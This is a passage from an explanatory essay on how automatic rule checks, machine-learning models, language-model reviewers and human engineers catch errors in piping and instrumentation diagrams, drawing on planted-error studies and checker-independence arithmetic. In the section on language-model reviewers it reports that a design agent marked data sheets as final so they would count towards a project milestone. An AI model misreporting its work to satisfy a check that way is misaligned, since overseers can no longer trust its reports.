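Some omissions leave a visible gap. The missing flow values in the gas-storage files are blank fields, which a reader or a program can look for. If the brief names an item that the drawing omits, comparing the two also makes the omission fairly easy to find. In a *Spec2Control* diagram of part of a pulp mill, the model left out the block for control valve LV-103. Anyone checking the diagram against the valves in the specification would notice that it was missing.

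Omissions are difficult to catch when nobody has listed the missing items. *Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs* (Schulze Balhorn, Seijsener et al., 2025) describes several in a sample P&ID that people drew to demonstrate the DEXPI format. The two pumps lack check valves, isolation valves, drains, and strainers to keep out solids that could damage them. The vessel has no level instrument, so it could overflow without warning.

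The group requires the level instrument and the isolation valves but only suggests the check valve and strainer, so whether a missing component is an error depends partly on the service. A clean liquid might not need a strainer, but the reviewer has to know that the liquid is clean.

Schweidtmann's ammonia plant had a problem much like the missing protection on E-101. Some of its heat exchangers had a large pressure difference between their two sides, and the agents had not accounted for a tube bursting until the reviewing agents noticed the omission. The relief study, also done by an agent, lists eight situations that may need protection but have no device shown on the P&IDs. Language models can therefore sometimes find this kind of omission as well as make it.

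A separately compiled list makes omissions easier to see. If an instrument engineer writes the instrument list from the control requirements and not from the P&ID, a transmitter missing from the P&ID will still be on the list, and a simple comparison of the two will reveal the omission.

### Values and choices that look right

Suppose the solvent line to E-101 carries 30 cubic metres an hour, and the draft gives it a diameter of 50 mm. That is an ordinary pipe size, and nothing else on the sheet conflicts with it. To find the error, the reviewer has to take the flow from the PFD and divide it by the cross-section of the pipe:

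- 50 mm pipe: 0.0083 m³/s ÷ 0.0020 m² ≈ 4.2 m/s
- 80 mm pipe: 0.0083 m³/s ÷ 0.0050 m² ≈ 1.7 m/s

Designers commonly keep liquids moving at between about 1 and 3 metres a second, because faster flow wastes pressure and can wear the pipe. Calculating the velocity in one line takes a minute, but a set of P&IDs has hundreds of lines, so a reviewer will do it only for the ones that look suspicious.

To test his platform's checks, Schweidtmann planted a similar error by changing a pump's operating pressure on its data sheet from 31 bar to 3.1 bar. Many pumps run at 3.1 bar, but this one serves a vessel that works at far higher pressure, so the value is clearly wrong to anyone who knows what the pump is for.

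Two other planted errors in the same test are unsuitable designs. One specifies plain carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C, where that steel can become brittle. The other changes a let-down valve, which passes liquid from a high-pressure vessel to lower-pressure equipment, so that it opens when it loses its air supply. The liquid would then drain away, and high-pressure gas could follow it. The platform's rule checks identified none of these three errors, a problem Schweidtmann discusses under the heading "Consistent is not correct."

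Often neither failure position is safe in every respect. If FV-101 fails open, solvent keeps flowing into the reactor when the operators may want it to stop. If it fails shut while the steam is on, it traps liquid between itself and the check valve at the pump, and PSV-101 has to open. Most engineers would accept the second risk because the relief valve is there to handle it, but the right choice depends on how the reactor responds to extra feed. The P&ID shows the chosen position but not the reasoning behind it.

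A program can find some unsuitable designs once an engineer has written the objection as a rule. Schweidtmann's checks identified an emergency trip that used the same transmitter as the control loop it was meant to back up, so one faulty instrument would disable both. Finding the other unsuitable designs depends largely on who reviews the diagram. A materials engineer would probably question the carbon steel immediately, while a control engineer could have no reason to look at it.

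## What automatic checks find before an engineer looks

A program can check a diagram before an engineer opens it if the file stores objects and connections rather than just a picture. These checks run in seconds and are as thorough on the last diagram as on the first. They remove almost all errors of some kinds but none of others, so a reviewer needs to know which kinds remain.

### One rule, written out

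A rule check tests the design files against one stated condition and reports where they don't meet it. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues wrote such a rule for check valves on pumps. It is a useful example because it looks for a missing component.

Their program first turns the DEXPI file into a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a component, such as a pump or valve, and carries its type and attributes. Each arrow is a pipe or a signal and points in the direction of flow. For the solvent plant, part of the graph would run from P-101 to a check valve, then to an isolation valve, then to E-101. The rule is:

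*For every pump p and every component x: if a pipe runs from p to x, then x is a check valve.*

The program applies it in three steps:

1. Find every place where a pump leads to any component.
2. Find every place where a pump leads to a check valve, which leads to any component.
3. Report a missing check valve wherever the first search has a match that is not part of a match from the second.

The second search is needed because the first one matches every pump with an outlet, including those with a check valve. The rule also covers subtypes, so a reciprocating pump counts as a pump. Rules can also contain numbers, such as one that advises against globe valves as control valves, but only on pipes of 100 mm or more.

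The program applies the pattern literally. If the graph has a pipe reducer between the pump and the check valve, the rule as written would report the check valve as missing even though it is there. The order of the rules also matters. The group found that the program has to add isolation valves first, then strainers and check valves, or the parts end up in the wrong positions.

The group defined 33 rules from the literature, engineering rules of thumb and working practice at Fluor, an engineering contractor. They tried five on the DEXPI sample drawing, which has 33 components. In 0.016 seconds, the program found every fault that the five rules describe. The group calls this 100% accuracy, but a program that applies fixed rules should always find the faults they describe unless it has a bug. The program did not report that the vessel and heat exchangers in the drawing also lacked isolation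 valves and drains, because no rule covered this.

A rule could catch the missing relief valve on the steam side of E-101. A simple version would require a relief device on the weaker side of an exchanger if the pressure on the other side can exceed what the weaker side withstands. With 40 bar and 12 bar in the file, the program would report the omission. A practical version would need exceptions, for example where the liquid has an open path out through the steam system. But the check mainly depends on an engineer having thought of tube rupture before it runs.

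### Planted errors in the ammonia plant

Schweidtmann tested a much larger set of rules on his agents' design for a plant that would make 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents produced 14 P&ID sheets showing 52 pieces of equipment and 122 instruments, as well as a simulation, data sheets, a layout and a draft HAZOP. The 56 design sessions cost USD 224 in model fees. No independent engineer reviewed the design, so nobody knows how many errors it already contained.

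*Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) describes a platform that checks designs against 466 rules in four layers. The first layer checks the form of each file, for example whether a design temperature is a number with a unit. The second checks that files agree, for example that a line has the same diameter on the P&ID and in the line list. The third tests mass balances and simulations, and the fourth covers some safety requirements. The rules gave no errors and 268 warnings on the finished ammonia design.

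For each test, Schweidtmann planted one error in a fresh copy of the files, ran the checks and looked for new findings. He counted an error as identified only if a new finding named the wrong condition itself. Notices that a file had changed or that a result was out of date did not count.

| Planted errors | Present | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Written by someone who knew the rules | 19 | 19 |
| Written without sight of the rules | 12 | 4 |
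| Implausible but self-consistent values | 4 | 0 |

The 19 edits included enlarging a line in the line list but not on the P&ID, and listing an instrument that no drawing shows. Each edit targeted a particular rule, so the result confirms little more than that those rules work. The finding pointed to the edited file in only 12 cases and to the edited line in 10. In the others, a reviewer would have had to look for the cause.

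The 12 are more informative because a separate agent session wrote them on a copy that left out the checks, the agents' instructions and the earlier reviews. The separation was imperfect, since a few files still mentioned individual rules by name.

| Response of the checks | Errors written without sight of the rules |
|---|---|
| Identified the error (4) | Mistyped tag on a relief valve; one vessel placed on top of another; understated risk rating in the HAZOP; emergency trip sharing a transmitter with the control loop |
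| Reported only a change (5) | Relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure; plain carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C; vessel not rated for its lowest operating temperature; swapped digits in the cost estimate; wrong exchanger temperature in the decision log |
| Reported nothing (3) | Let-down valve changed to fail open; product delivered above its boiling point; wrong energy measure for exported steam |

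The relief valve error is the most surprising miss. The valve protects the vessel that separates ammonia at about 150 bar, and finding the error takes only a comparison of two numbers. Chung and colleagues' demonstration software had caught the same kind of mistake. The 466 rules didn't include that comparison, though it would be easy to add.

Checking the carbon steel would require a somewhat larger rule, with a table of which steels remain tough at which temperatures. The let-down valve is harder to check because a rule that every such valve must fail shut would be wrong for some services. The program would need information on what lies on both sides of the valve and whether failing open or failing shut is worse. In this plant, a downstream relief valve also has to handle gas breaking through the let-down valve, among other cases. The relief study had not calculated the capacity required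 for that case because nobody had sized the let-down valve.

Five errors raised a change signal, which could help an engineer find them. An engineer who is told that the drum's data sheet has changed, for example, may open it and notice the wrong steel. But the signal appeared only because Schweidtmann planted the errors in a finished design. A first draft would give no such signal, so the same five errors would probably be closer to complete misses.

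### How much weight 4 out of 12 can bear

The checks found four of the 12 errors, or 33%, but with so few errors the true rate could be very different. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 65%. If the true rate were 10%, the checks would find four or more of 12 errors in about one experiment in 40, and if it were 65%, they would find four or fewer about as rarely.

The 12 errors are not a random sample of the errors a design like this contains, although that calculation treats them as one. One language model chose them, and several concern the cost estimate, the layout or the environmental figures. Only four involve valves and instruments of the kind a P&ID shows, and the checks identified two of those. The experiment is good evidence that a perfect score on known errors does not carry over to new ones, but it is not a basis for predicting the detection rate on another project.

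The four implausible values were a harder test, and Schweidtmann did not expect the rules to assess them. One was the pump pressure that was wrong by a factor of ten. Another lowered the ammonia separator's design pressure from 161 to 100 bar in both the equipment list and the data sheet, although the vessel operates at about 147 bar. The comparison between the two documents passed because both listed 100 bar.

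Two details make the result look a little worse for a reviewer. The platform reported the shared transmitter at its lowest severity level, which would not stop anyone from accepting the change. The experiment also subtracted the 268 existing warnings before counting. A reviewer of a first draft has no earlier version whose warnings can be subtracted, and has to find the warning that matters among all the others.

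Every error the checks miss can become a new rule, and a company with years of marked-up drawings has plenty of material. Engineers would have to write and maintain these rules, and Schulze Balhorn and colleagues warn that interactions between rules get harder to manage as the set grows. The rules would also always be based on errors that somebody has already thought of. A report with no errors can therefore mean very little. In a separate test, an agent raised the plant's capacity by 20% without resizing the equipment, and the checks reported no errors.

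### When the program has to read the drawing first

The ammonia files stored the equipment and lines as data from the start. When a company has only a CAD drawing or a PDF, a program has to extract this data before it can check anything. If it misreads a line number, it will apply the rules to the wrong line.

*Automated P&ID Compliance Checking via LLM-Based Code Generation* (Youn, Uhm and colleagues, European Conference on Computing in Construction, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes the checking program but does not do the checking. The model translates a rule from ordinary language into formal logic and then into Python code. One example rule requires insulation on any pipe at 65 °C or more. An engineer can read and test the code, which gives the same answer every time.

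The program reads DXF files, a CAD format that stores each piece of text with its position on the page. It recognises tags by their pattern of letters and digits, then searches a fixed distance around each tag for its specifications. The group tested it on four P&IDs from a unit that cleans sour water, a refinery waste stream. They used F1 to score the extracted items against a list they had made by hand.

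F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that the program extracted. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the most difficult drawing, the program extracted eight process streams, of which four were correct, and missed three real ones. Precision was 50% (4/8), recall was 57% (4/7), and F1 was 53%. All the errors came from streams without text marking where they start and end.

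For comparison, the group gave one of the drawings to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an image.

| Items | Model reading the image, one drawing | Code reading the CAD file, same drawing | Code, all four drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing information | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equipment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lines | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Process streams | 71.4% | 100% | 86.3% |
| Overall F1 | 55.9% | 100% | 97.5% |

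The paper's summary compares 97.5% with 55.9%, but those figures come from different sets of drawings. The gap is even larger on the shared drawing. The image result is weak evidence about current models, because Youn and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, and chose it over a more capable model to save time and money. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) found that models reconstruct the connections in a drawing substantially better when the prompt includes the process context and design rules. Still, a company that has the CAD file has no good reason to start from an image of it.

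The program made 587 checks on the four drawings, and all of them passed. Nobody planted any errors in the drawings, so none of these scores measures what share of design errors the program finds. The program also gave 13 warnings for unlisted material codes and missing equipment details. The group attributed these to incomplete source data and did not count them as violations. But some of the rules were meant to catch missing equipment details, so the clean result depends partly on what the group counted as a violation.

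The nine rules the group used are simple checks, such as whether each line has a diameter, a number and a material class. The group left out two other simple rules, one of which covers the failure position of valves, and left rules that involve conditions or calculations for later work. A reviewer would gladly hand over the nine checks, because confirming that each of 101 lines has a properly formed number is dull work that people do badly.

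Chakraborty (2026), in *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners*, reports that two large contractors, Fluor and MAIRE, are working with the software company Octave to develop AI tools for P&ID compliance checks. Buyers of these tools should ask for results on planted errors that the developers had not seen, because a high score for reading drawings can easily be mistaken for a high score for finding errors.

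### Two earlier attempts to learn errors from examples

Before language models were good enough to review drawings, engineers tried training smaller models on examples of mistakes. This avoids writing rules, but somebody has to collect the examples.

McDermott, a contractor that builds oil and gas plants, trained an image-recognition model on four typical design errors. *Using artificial intelligence to find design errors in the engineering drawings* (Dzhusupova, Banotra and colleagues, 2023) lists them: a check valve drawn the wrong way round, a missing drain beside a control valve that fails shut, a wrongly directed valve in a pump's warm-up bypass, and a butterfly valve with no room to swing open. The model learned correct and incorrect versions of each arrangement. The team collected more than 15,000 piping and instrumentation diagrams from 15 projects, and its engineers labelled 8,392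 examples by hand.

On drawings from a new client, the model recognised 160 of 230 patterns (70%) because that client drew its symbols differently. After the team retrained it on the new symbols, it recognised 309 of 310. In a separate validation on 234 drawings, precision was 0.82 and recall 0.84. These counts include both correct and incorrect arrangements, so neither figure measures how often the model detects errors.

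McDermott's process engineers took about six hours to check 98 drawings by hand, and the team counted those hours as time saved. The automatic checks save that time only if the engineers stop looking for these four errors themselves. I would be wary of letting them stop on a new client's drawings, given the drop to 70%.

Schulze Balhorn, Caballero and Schweidtmann (2024), in *Toward autocorrection of chemical process flowsheets using large language models*, treated flowsheet errors like grammatical errors. Their model reads a flowsheet as a line of text and writes a corrected version. They built 500,000 artificial pairs of faulty and correct flowsheets from 27 common arrangements and faulty versions of them, and trained the model on 80% of the pairs. On new artificial flowsheets, its first answer matched the intended correction 80.1% of the time.

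About 60% of the flowsheets behind that score had no error, so a program that copied every input unchanged would have scored about 60%. The model either repaired only about half of the faulty flowsheets, or repaired more but damaged some sound ones. The group saw it introduce new errors in some cases, which a rule check that only reports problems can't do.

### Language models as reviewers

A general language model can comment on problems that nobody has written a rule for. In the ammonia project, agents reviewed the design in 26 sessions and recorded 93 findings, of which 2 were high severity, 39 medium and 52 low. They sent work back 13 times.

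Some of the findings were substantive engineering problems. Besides the missing tube-rupture cases, the reviewers noticed that the designers had used heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at 150 bar. One reviewer also found that an agent had marked data sheets as final so that they would count towards a project milestone. A rule check would be unlikely to find any of these problems, and the agent had marked the data sheets as final specifically to satisfy a check.

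But nobody knows how many errors the reviewer agents missed, or how many of their 93 findings an engineer would agree with. Schweidtmann tested only the rule checks on planted errors, so the reviewer agents have no measured detection rate. The two conflicting heat duties for furnace H-101 were still in the files after the reviews.

The reviewers also ran on the same model as the designers. Schweidtmann and Demeyer argue that such a reviewer is not truly independent, and that its output is evidence for a human reviewer and does not replace verification. In a hypothetical case, suppose a designer leaves out 10 necessary items and a reviewer normally catches 70% of omissions. About 3 items stay missing if the reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to the designer's, but as many as 10 could if the reviewer tends to overlook the same things.

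The ammonia plant probably falls somewhere in between. The reviewers worked in separate sessions with different instructions, and they noticed the tube-rupture omission. It is also unclear in related fields how much the errors of different agents overlap. *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) found no measurements of this overlap for drawings of machine parts, and no test of an AI review from start to finish.

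The best evidence on overlap comes from a distant field, the review of psychology papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers by changing or deleting text, then gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors, and the worst found 30.

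Running the same model three times found nothing more. Combining different models' results raised the total to 91, and adding the commercial tools brought it to 93. So a company that wants a second automatic check of a diagram should probably use a model from a different developer. Rerunning the first model is easier to arrange but may add very little.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures, which readers need to rule out selective reporting. The remaining text read normally. The systems found some other deletions, and the study gives no separate detection rate for omissions, so these results don't show that models can't detect them.

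These numbers may not carry over directly to P&IDs. A psychology paper is continuous prose, while a P&ID is a network with strong conventions about what belongs next to a pump or a vessel, which may make gaps easier to notice. A language model also did the scoring, with only spot checks by hand, and newer models may do better. The pattern is still worth taking seriously because a missing relief valve, like the deleted statement, leaves everything else on the page consistent.

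Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and nobody has established how many of the others were right. At a similar rate, comments on a set of 120 P&IDs could take an engineer days to work through. An engineer can verify the findings of a rule check quickly because each refers to one stated condition.

### What is left for the engineer

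If the automatic checks find no errors in the solvent plant's draft, and their rules resemble those on Schweidtmann's platform, the engineer can reasonably skip comparing tags between the P&ID and the equipment list and checking line sizes against the line list. A full set of drawings involves hundreds of these comparisons, and programs make them more reliably than people do.

The engineer still has to check whether the numbers and choices suit this plant. PSV-101 may open at the pressure on its data sheet, but that pressure has to be right for E-101. The material has to suit the coldest temperature the equipment will reach, including during start-up and shutdown. The file gives a failure position for FV-101, and somebody who understands the reactor has to decide whether it is right. A reviewing model may help by flagging some of these problems, but if it flags none, that is only weak evidence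 that the choices are right.

Omissions deserve the most review time. To find them, the engineer can list what could burst, overfill, run backwards or lose its cooling, then look for the item on the drawing that deals with each hazard.

A list of the rules that ran, as well as the findings, would help the engineer. Schweidtmann and Demeyer want every proposed change to show which checks ran and which did not. Without that list, a report with no findings looks the same whether the program found the heat exchangers protected against tube rupture or had no rule for it. If the rule was missing, the list lets the engineer see that tube rupture was not checked and start the review there.

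## How many errors human checkers find

The automatic checks leave the harder errors in the solvent plant's draft for the engineer to find. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that counts how many planted errors engineers catch in P&IDs. This is surprising, since Schulze Balhorn and colleagues report that a project can have thousands of pages to review. The closest measurements are of people checking spreadsheets, software designs, structural calculations and simulated rail traffic.

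### One careful reader finds about half

*Thinking is Bad* (2008) collects detection rates from studies of several kinds of checking. In all of these studies, people looked at every word, statement or formula rather than a sample.

| What people checked | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Typing errors that make a non-word ("ther" for "there") | 85–95% |
| Typing errors that make another real word ("love" for "live") | About 70% |
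| Spreadsheets with planted errors, one inspector | 50–60% |
| Software, one inspector | 40–60% |
| Software, a group of inspectors | 70–80% |

A misspelt tag is like "ther", a non-word that looks wrong by itself. A 50 mm line that should be 80 mm is more like "love" typed in place of another word, because 50 mm is a valid pipe size. Checkers detect far fewer than 70% of grammatical errors, which a reader can see only by following the whole sentence.

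People are much better at writing formulas correctly than at finding errors in them, and they get 95% to 98% right. A spreadsheet with 1,000 formulas would therefore contain 20 to 50 errors, and 10 to 25 would remain after an inspector found half of them.

Most of these studies used planted errors, but *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used 97 errors that people had made by accident while building spreadsheets. Each participant inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it had any errors. They found 54 of the 97, or 56%, which is close to the rate for planted errors. Planting errors therefore doesn't seem to distort the result much, at least for spreadsheets.

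The study also separates mistakes, where the person intended the wrong thing, from execution errors, where the person slipped in carrying out the right intention. On a P&ID, choosing the wrong failure position for FV-101 after misunderstanding the reactor would be a mistake, and typing 5 bar for 50 would be an execution error. Participants found 48% of the mistakes and 69% of the execution errors. The counts behind these two figures add up to 50, not 54, and there were only about 16 execution errors, so the gap could be partly chance, but it fits the pattern in proofreading.

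Two commercial checking programs did far worse on the same spreadsheets. They were best at finding execution errors, but flagged under 2% of them. People also did better on execution errors than on other kinds, so the programs did little to help catch the errors that the human inspectors missed.

### Two ways of reading software diagrams

The closest experiment to one on P&IDs used software diagrams. In *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999) gave 18 practitioners the design documents for two small systems, an online quiz and a shop till. The designs used UML, a standard notation that shows software as boxes and links. Each document had about 20 pages of diagrams and text, with 21 errors in one and 19 in the other. The researchers had made some by accident while preparing the documents and planted the rest.

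Every participant checked one document with a checklist and the other from an assigned viewpoint. The checklist had 18 questions, such as whether each name was unique and whether the diagrams agreed with the earlier analysis of what the system should do. The checklist listed where to look for each answer, but not how to work it out.

For viewpoint reading, participants took the role of designer, tester or implementer. Their instructions were to produce something from the document before judging it. The tester, for example, wrote test cases for each operation, followed them through the diagrams and compared the outcome with the analysis. The implementer checked whether the design had everything a programmer would need to build the system.

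The researchers then grouped the participants into six teams of three, with one person from each viewpoint, and counted the errors that at least one member had found.

| | Checklist | Viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by the team | 43% | 58% |
| Reading time per error found | 85 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Meeting time per error found | 47 minutes | 13 minutes |

The times are totals for all three people. There was no time limit, and the checklist teams spent longer reading but found fewer errors. If the two methods were equally good, a difference in detection this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

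Laitenberger and colleagues attribute the result to several weaknesses of checklists. The questions usually come from past errors, so they don't prompt readers to look for new kinds of error. Every reader also has to check everything, which can overwhelm them with detail, and the checklist doesn't record how they reached an answer. In the experiment, most participants ticked every box, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had done the checks.

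This result should be read with caution. The researchers had helped develop viewpoint reading, and they wrote the checklist themselves because they could find none for this kind of document. A company's own checklist, improved over twenty projects, might do better. None of the participants had inspected a design before, and their median programming experience was two years. The viewpoint readers also had more detailed instructions, which could explain part of their advantage. Viewpoint reading also did better in an earlier study, in which 60 professional developers inspected program code, but results for related methods are mixed. Two experiments with students found no benefit from assigning readers particular types of error.

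The idea is easy to adapt to the solvent plant. One reader could act as the fitter who has to remove P-101, and write down which valves to close and where the liquid drains. Another could act as the operator starting the plant from cold. A third could list everything that might over-pressurise each side of E-101, then look for the device that protects against each cause. That list would include a burst tube, and the reader would find no device on the steam side that protects against it. A checklist question such as "Are all relief valves correctly set?" would not reveal this gap, because PSV-101 is correctly set.

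The team meetings found very few errors that no member had already found alone. Other research on software inspection has had similar results. If this also holds for P&IDs, the review meeting is mainly useful for settling comments, and each engineer needs to read the drawings beforehand.

### Error size, time and experience

In structural engineering, as in process engineering, a wrong number in a calculation can end up in what gets built. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, built mathematical models of three kinds of check: self-checking by the designer, a detailed independent check, and an overview check. Each model covers the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience.

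The data on self-checking came from engineering students who rechecked their own exam answers. For the other two checks, Stewart and Melchers surveyed practising engineers. Because the groups and their tasks differed, the study can't show how much better an independent check is than a self-check. *Checking Models in Structural Design* describes its data as limited and its results as preliminary.

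An earlier survey by the same pair, *Human error in structural reliability IV*, planted several errors in calculations of the wind load on a low building and gave them to practising engineers. It compared detection with both the size of each error and its effect on the finished design. A large error in a minor load may hardly change a beam, while raising PSV-101 from 50 to 55 bar is only a 10% change but removes the protection the valve was meant to give. The engineers' results did not fit the models then in use, which Stewart and Melchers judged too simplistic.

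Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, describe one early model in which detection depends on checking time through an exponential distribution. In its simplest form:

share found after time t = 1 − e^(−kt)

The constant k describes how quickly the checker finds errors. If the first hour finds half the errors, the second finds half of what is left, bringing the total to 75%, and the third brings it to 87.5%. The formula is convenient for planning, but it treats every error as equally easy to find. An engineer who has no reason to think about tube rupture will not find the missing relief valve by looking at the same sheet for another hour. According to Ren and colleagues, research on human error in structural design was most active in the 1980s and 1990s, which may be why nobody has replaced these surveys with larger experiments.

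Simulations help explain why checkers miss particular errors, but they don't measure how many errors real engineers would miss. Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, simulated an engineer designing a concrete beam in eleven steps. The simulation introduced errors at rates taken from surveys, roughly 1.3% for each arithmetic operation and for each value looked up in a table. The simulated engineer repeated the work whenever a result looked unreasonable.

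| Kind of error | Errors per 100 designs before self-checking | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.5 | 2.7 | 87% |
| Reading a value from a chart | 1.8 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 5.0 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Choosing a standard size from a table | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |

A calculation error is often large enough to give an absurd beam, but someone who misreads a table tends to pick a neighbouring value, which gives a believable one. The simulated engineer rejected a depth only if it was more than 50% off. The 50 mm solvent line is much like a misread table value.

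Stewart assumed that leaving out a step would always halt the design. This is sensible for a calculation, because the next step needs the missing number, but it isn't true of a P&ID. The steam side of E-101 can lack a relief valve and every later step, from the line list to the purchase orders, can still go ahead.

A supervisor may add less than the designer's own check if both rely on whether the result looks realistic. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated such a case for a concrete frame. The share of designs without errors was 78% with no checks, 85% after self-checking and 89% after a supervisor also checked. The supervisor corrected only about a quarter of the remaining faulty designs, but these included nearly all the designs with far too little steel, so counting corrected designs understates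 the value of the check. De Haan and colleagues call their underlying error rates quite subjective and recommend using the model only to compare one design process with another.

### What a second check adds

Companies often assume that a second check multiplies the protection. If the checkers' detection rates are d₁ and d₂, the share of errors that both miss is:

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Two checkers who each find 50% of errors would both miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of them. But this calculation holds only if their misses are independent, meaning an error the first checker missed is no more likely than any other to escape the second. Even *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, which treats checking as a series of trials like coin tosses, calls the usual independence assumptions restrictive.

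Suppose a set of P&IDs has 20 errors. Ten are easy, and any checker has an 80% chance of finding each one. The other ten are hard, with a 20% chance. (The figures are invented.) The average detection rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that 5 errors will remain after two checks. The real calculation has to treat the two groups separately:

- Easy errors: 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 left
- Hard errors: 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 left

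On average 6.8 errors remain, not 5, and nearly all of them are hard. More checks of the same kind make the prediction worse.

| Checks | Left, predicted from the 50% average | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

A project manager who saw four signatures and a 50% detection rate would expect about one error to remain, but there are likely to be four. The checkers in this example never spoke to each other and share no training. The prediction fails only because some errors are harder than others for everyone to find.

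A more general formula adds a correction:

share missed by both = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) + c

Here c is the covariance of the two checkers' detection rates across the errors. It is positive if they tend to find the same errors and negative if each tends to find the errors the other misses. In the example, both checkers are 0.3 above their average on the easy errors and 0.3 below it on the hard ones, so c is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The share missed by both is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, or 6.8 of the 20 errors.

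If the second checker is replaced by a specialist who finds 80% of the hard errors but only 20% of the easy ones, the specialist's average is still 50%, but c becomes −0.09. The share missed falls to 0.16, or 3.2 errors. In this example, changing who does the second check removes more errors than adding a third and fourth checker like the first. This is the best argument for viewpoint reading, and for having a materials engineer look at the drum at −33 °C.

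The published figures are consistent with inspectors finding many of the same errors. If three software inspectors each found 50% of the errors independently, together they would find 87.5%, but groups typically find 70% to 80%. Laitenberger's checklist teams found a combined 43%, which could mean that each person found about 17% independently of the others, or that all three found the same 43%. The actual overlap is probably somewhere between these two cases, and a company that records only the team's total can't tell how much its third reader contributes.

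### Checking together or apart

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs that checked independently were more accurate than pairs that checked together. Participants also did better when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to combine and analyse information. Interruptions made no clear difference.

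The difference between matching and analysis tasks in the rail simulation probably applies to P&ID review too, since an engineer does matching when comparing a tag with a list and analysis when deciding whether FV-101 should fail open. The settings are very different, though, and a process engineer can work for days on one set of drawings.

*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) reviews checking at a UK nuclear site, where a large share of the checks had been subject to routine human failure. It lists several ways in which a second check loses its independence. Some checks had become a habit, with little real attention to the work. Staff assumed that someone else would spot any error, or did not like to challenge a person who outranked them. Some tasks are also set up so that the first person can pass on what they expect the second to see.

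The way a company circulates a drawing can cause the last problem. If one print of the solvent plant goes from desk to desk, the control engineer sees the process engineer's marks before starting to read, and may take the absence of marks near E-101 as a sign that E-101 is fine. Giving each engineer a clean print avoids this, but somebody then has to merge the comments.

Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) makes a similar distinction in medicine between independent checks and primed ones, where the second person already knows the first person's answer. It cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors than single checking. Watson and Sides cite a 2012 review that reached a similar conclusion. Double checks may still help, since there are few good studies and hospitals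 mean different things by a double check, but a large, reliable benefit should have been easier to find.

A second checker may add little or nothing. Suppose an engineer finds 50% of the errors when working alone but only 30% when a colleague will also check the drawing, and the colleague finds 30% too. Even if their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, about the same as one engineer working alone.

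### Applying the figures to a P&ID

A reasonable first guess is that a single engineer reading a P&ID carefully will find about half of the errors, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. Errors may be easier to find in P&IDs than in spreadsheets because P&IDs have stronger conventions, and an experienced process engineer knows what normally surrounds a pump. But the software and spreadsheet inspectors had far less material to check.

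The viewpoint teams spent roughly eight combined hours reading a document of about 20 pages, or 25 minutes a page. At that pace, a set of 120 P&IDs would take 50 hours, or about 17 for each of three readers. The review could take much longer, because a P&ID sheet usually holds more than a page of a small software design. Software inspectors catch fewer errors when they rush or work too long, and a project team waiting for its drawings has reason to rush.

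The guess of one half also assumes a normal mix of easy and hard errors, which automatic checks change. If a program removed the ten easy errors from the invented set of 20, the engineer would find only 20% of the rest. About 8 errors would remain after both checks, compared with 10 after the engineer's check alone. But the engineer's measured detection rate would fall from 50% to 20%, and someone might wrongly conclude that the engineer had become careless. It would also be wrong to apply a rate measured on unchecked drawings to ones that a program has already cleaned.

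These studies give no good figure for omissions. Laitenberger's documents included errors of completeness, but the study reports only the total found. The proofreading and spreadsheet results suggest that people are worse at finding errors that take more understanding to spot. Noticing a missing relief valve takes a lot of understanding, so a detection rate well below half seems likely. All these experiments also used designs made by people, so they don't measure the effect of over-trust, the tendency to check a machine's output less carefully than necessary.

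An experiment on real P&IDs would not be hard to set up. Researchers could start from the errors that Schweidtmann planted in the ammonia plant, add a dozen omissions, give the files to twenty process engineers, and record which errors each one finds and how long it takes. Recording each engineer's results, rather than only totals, would also show how far their misses overlap.

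## What happens when engineers review machine-made diagrams

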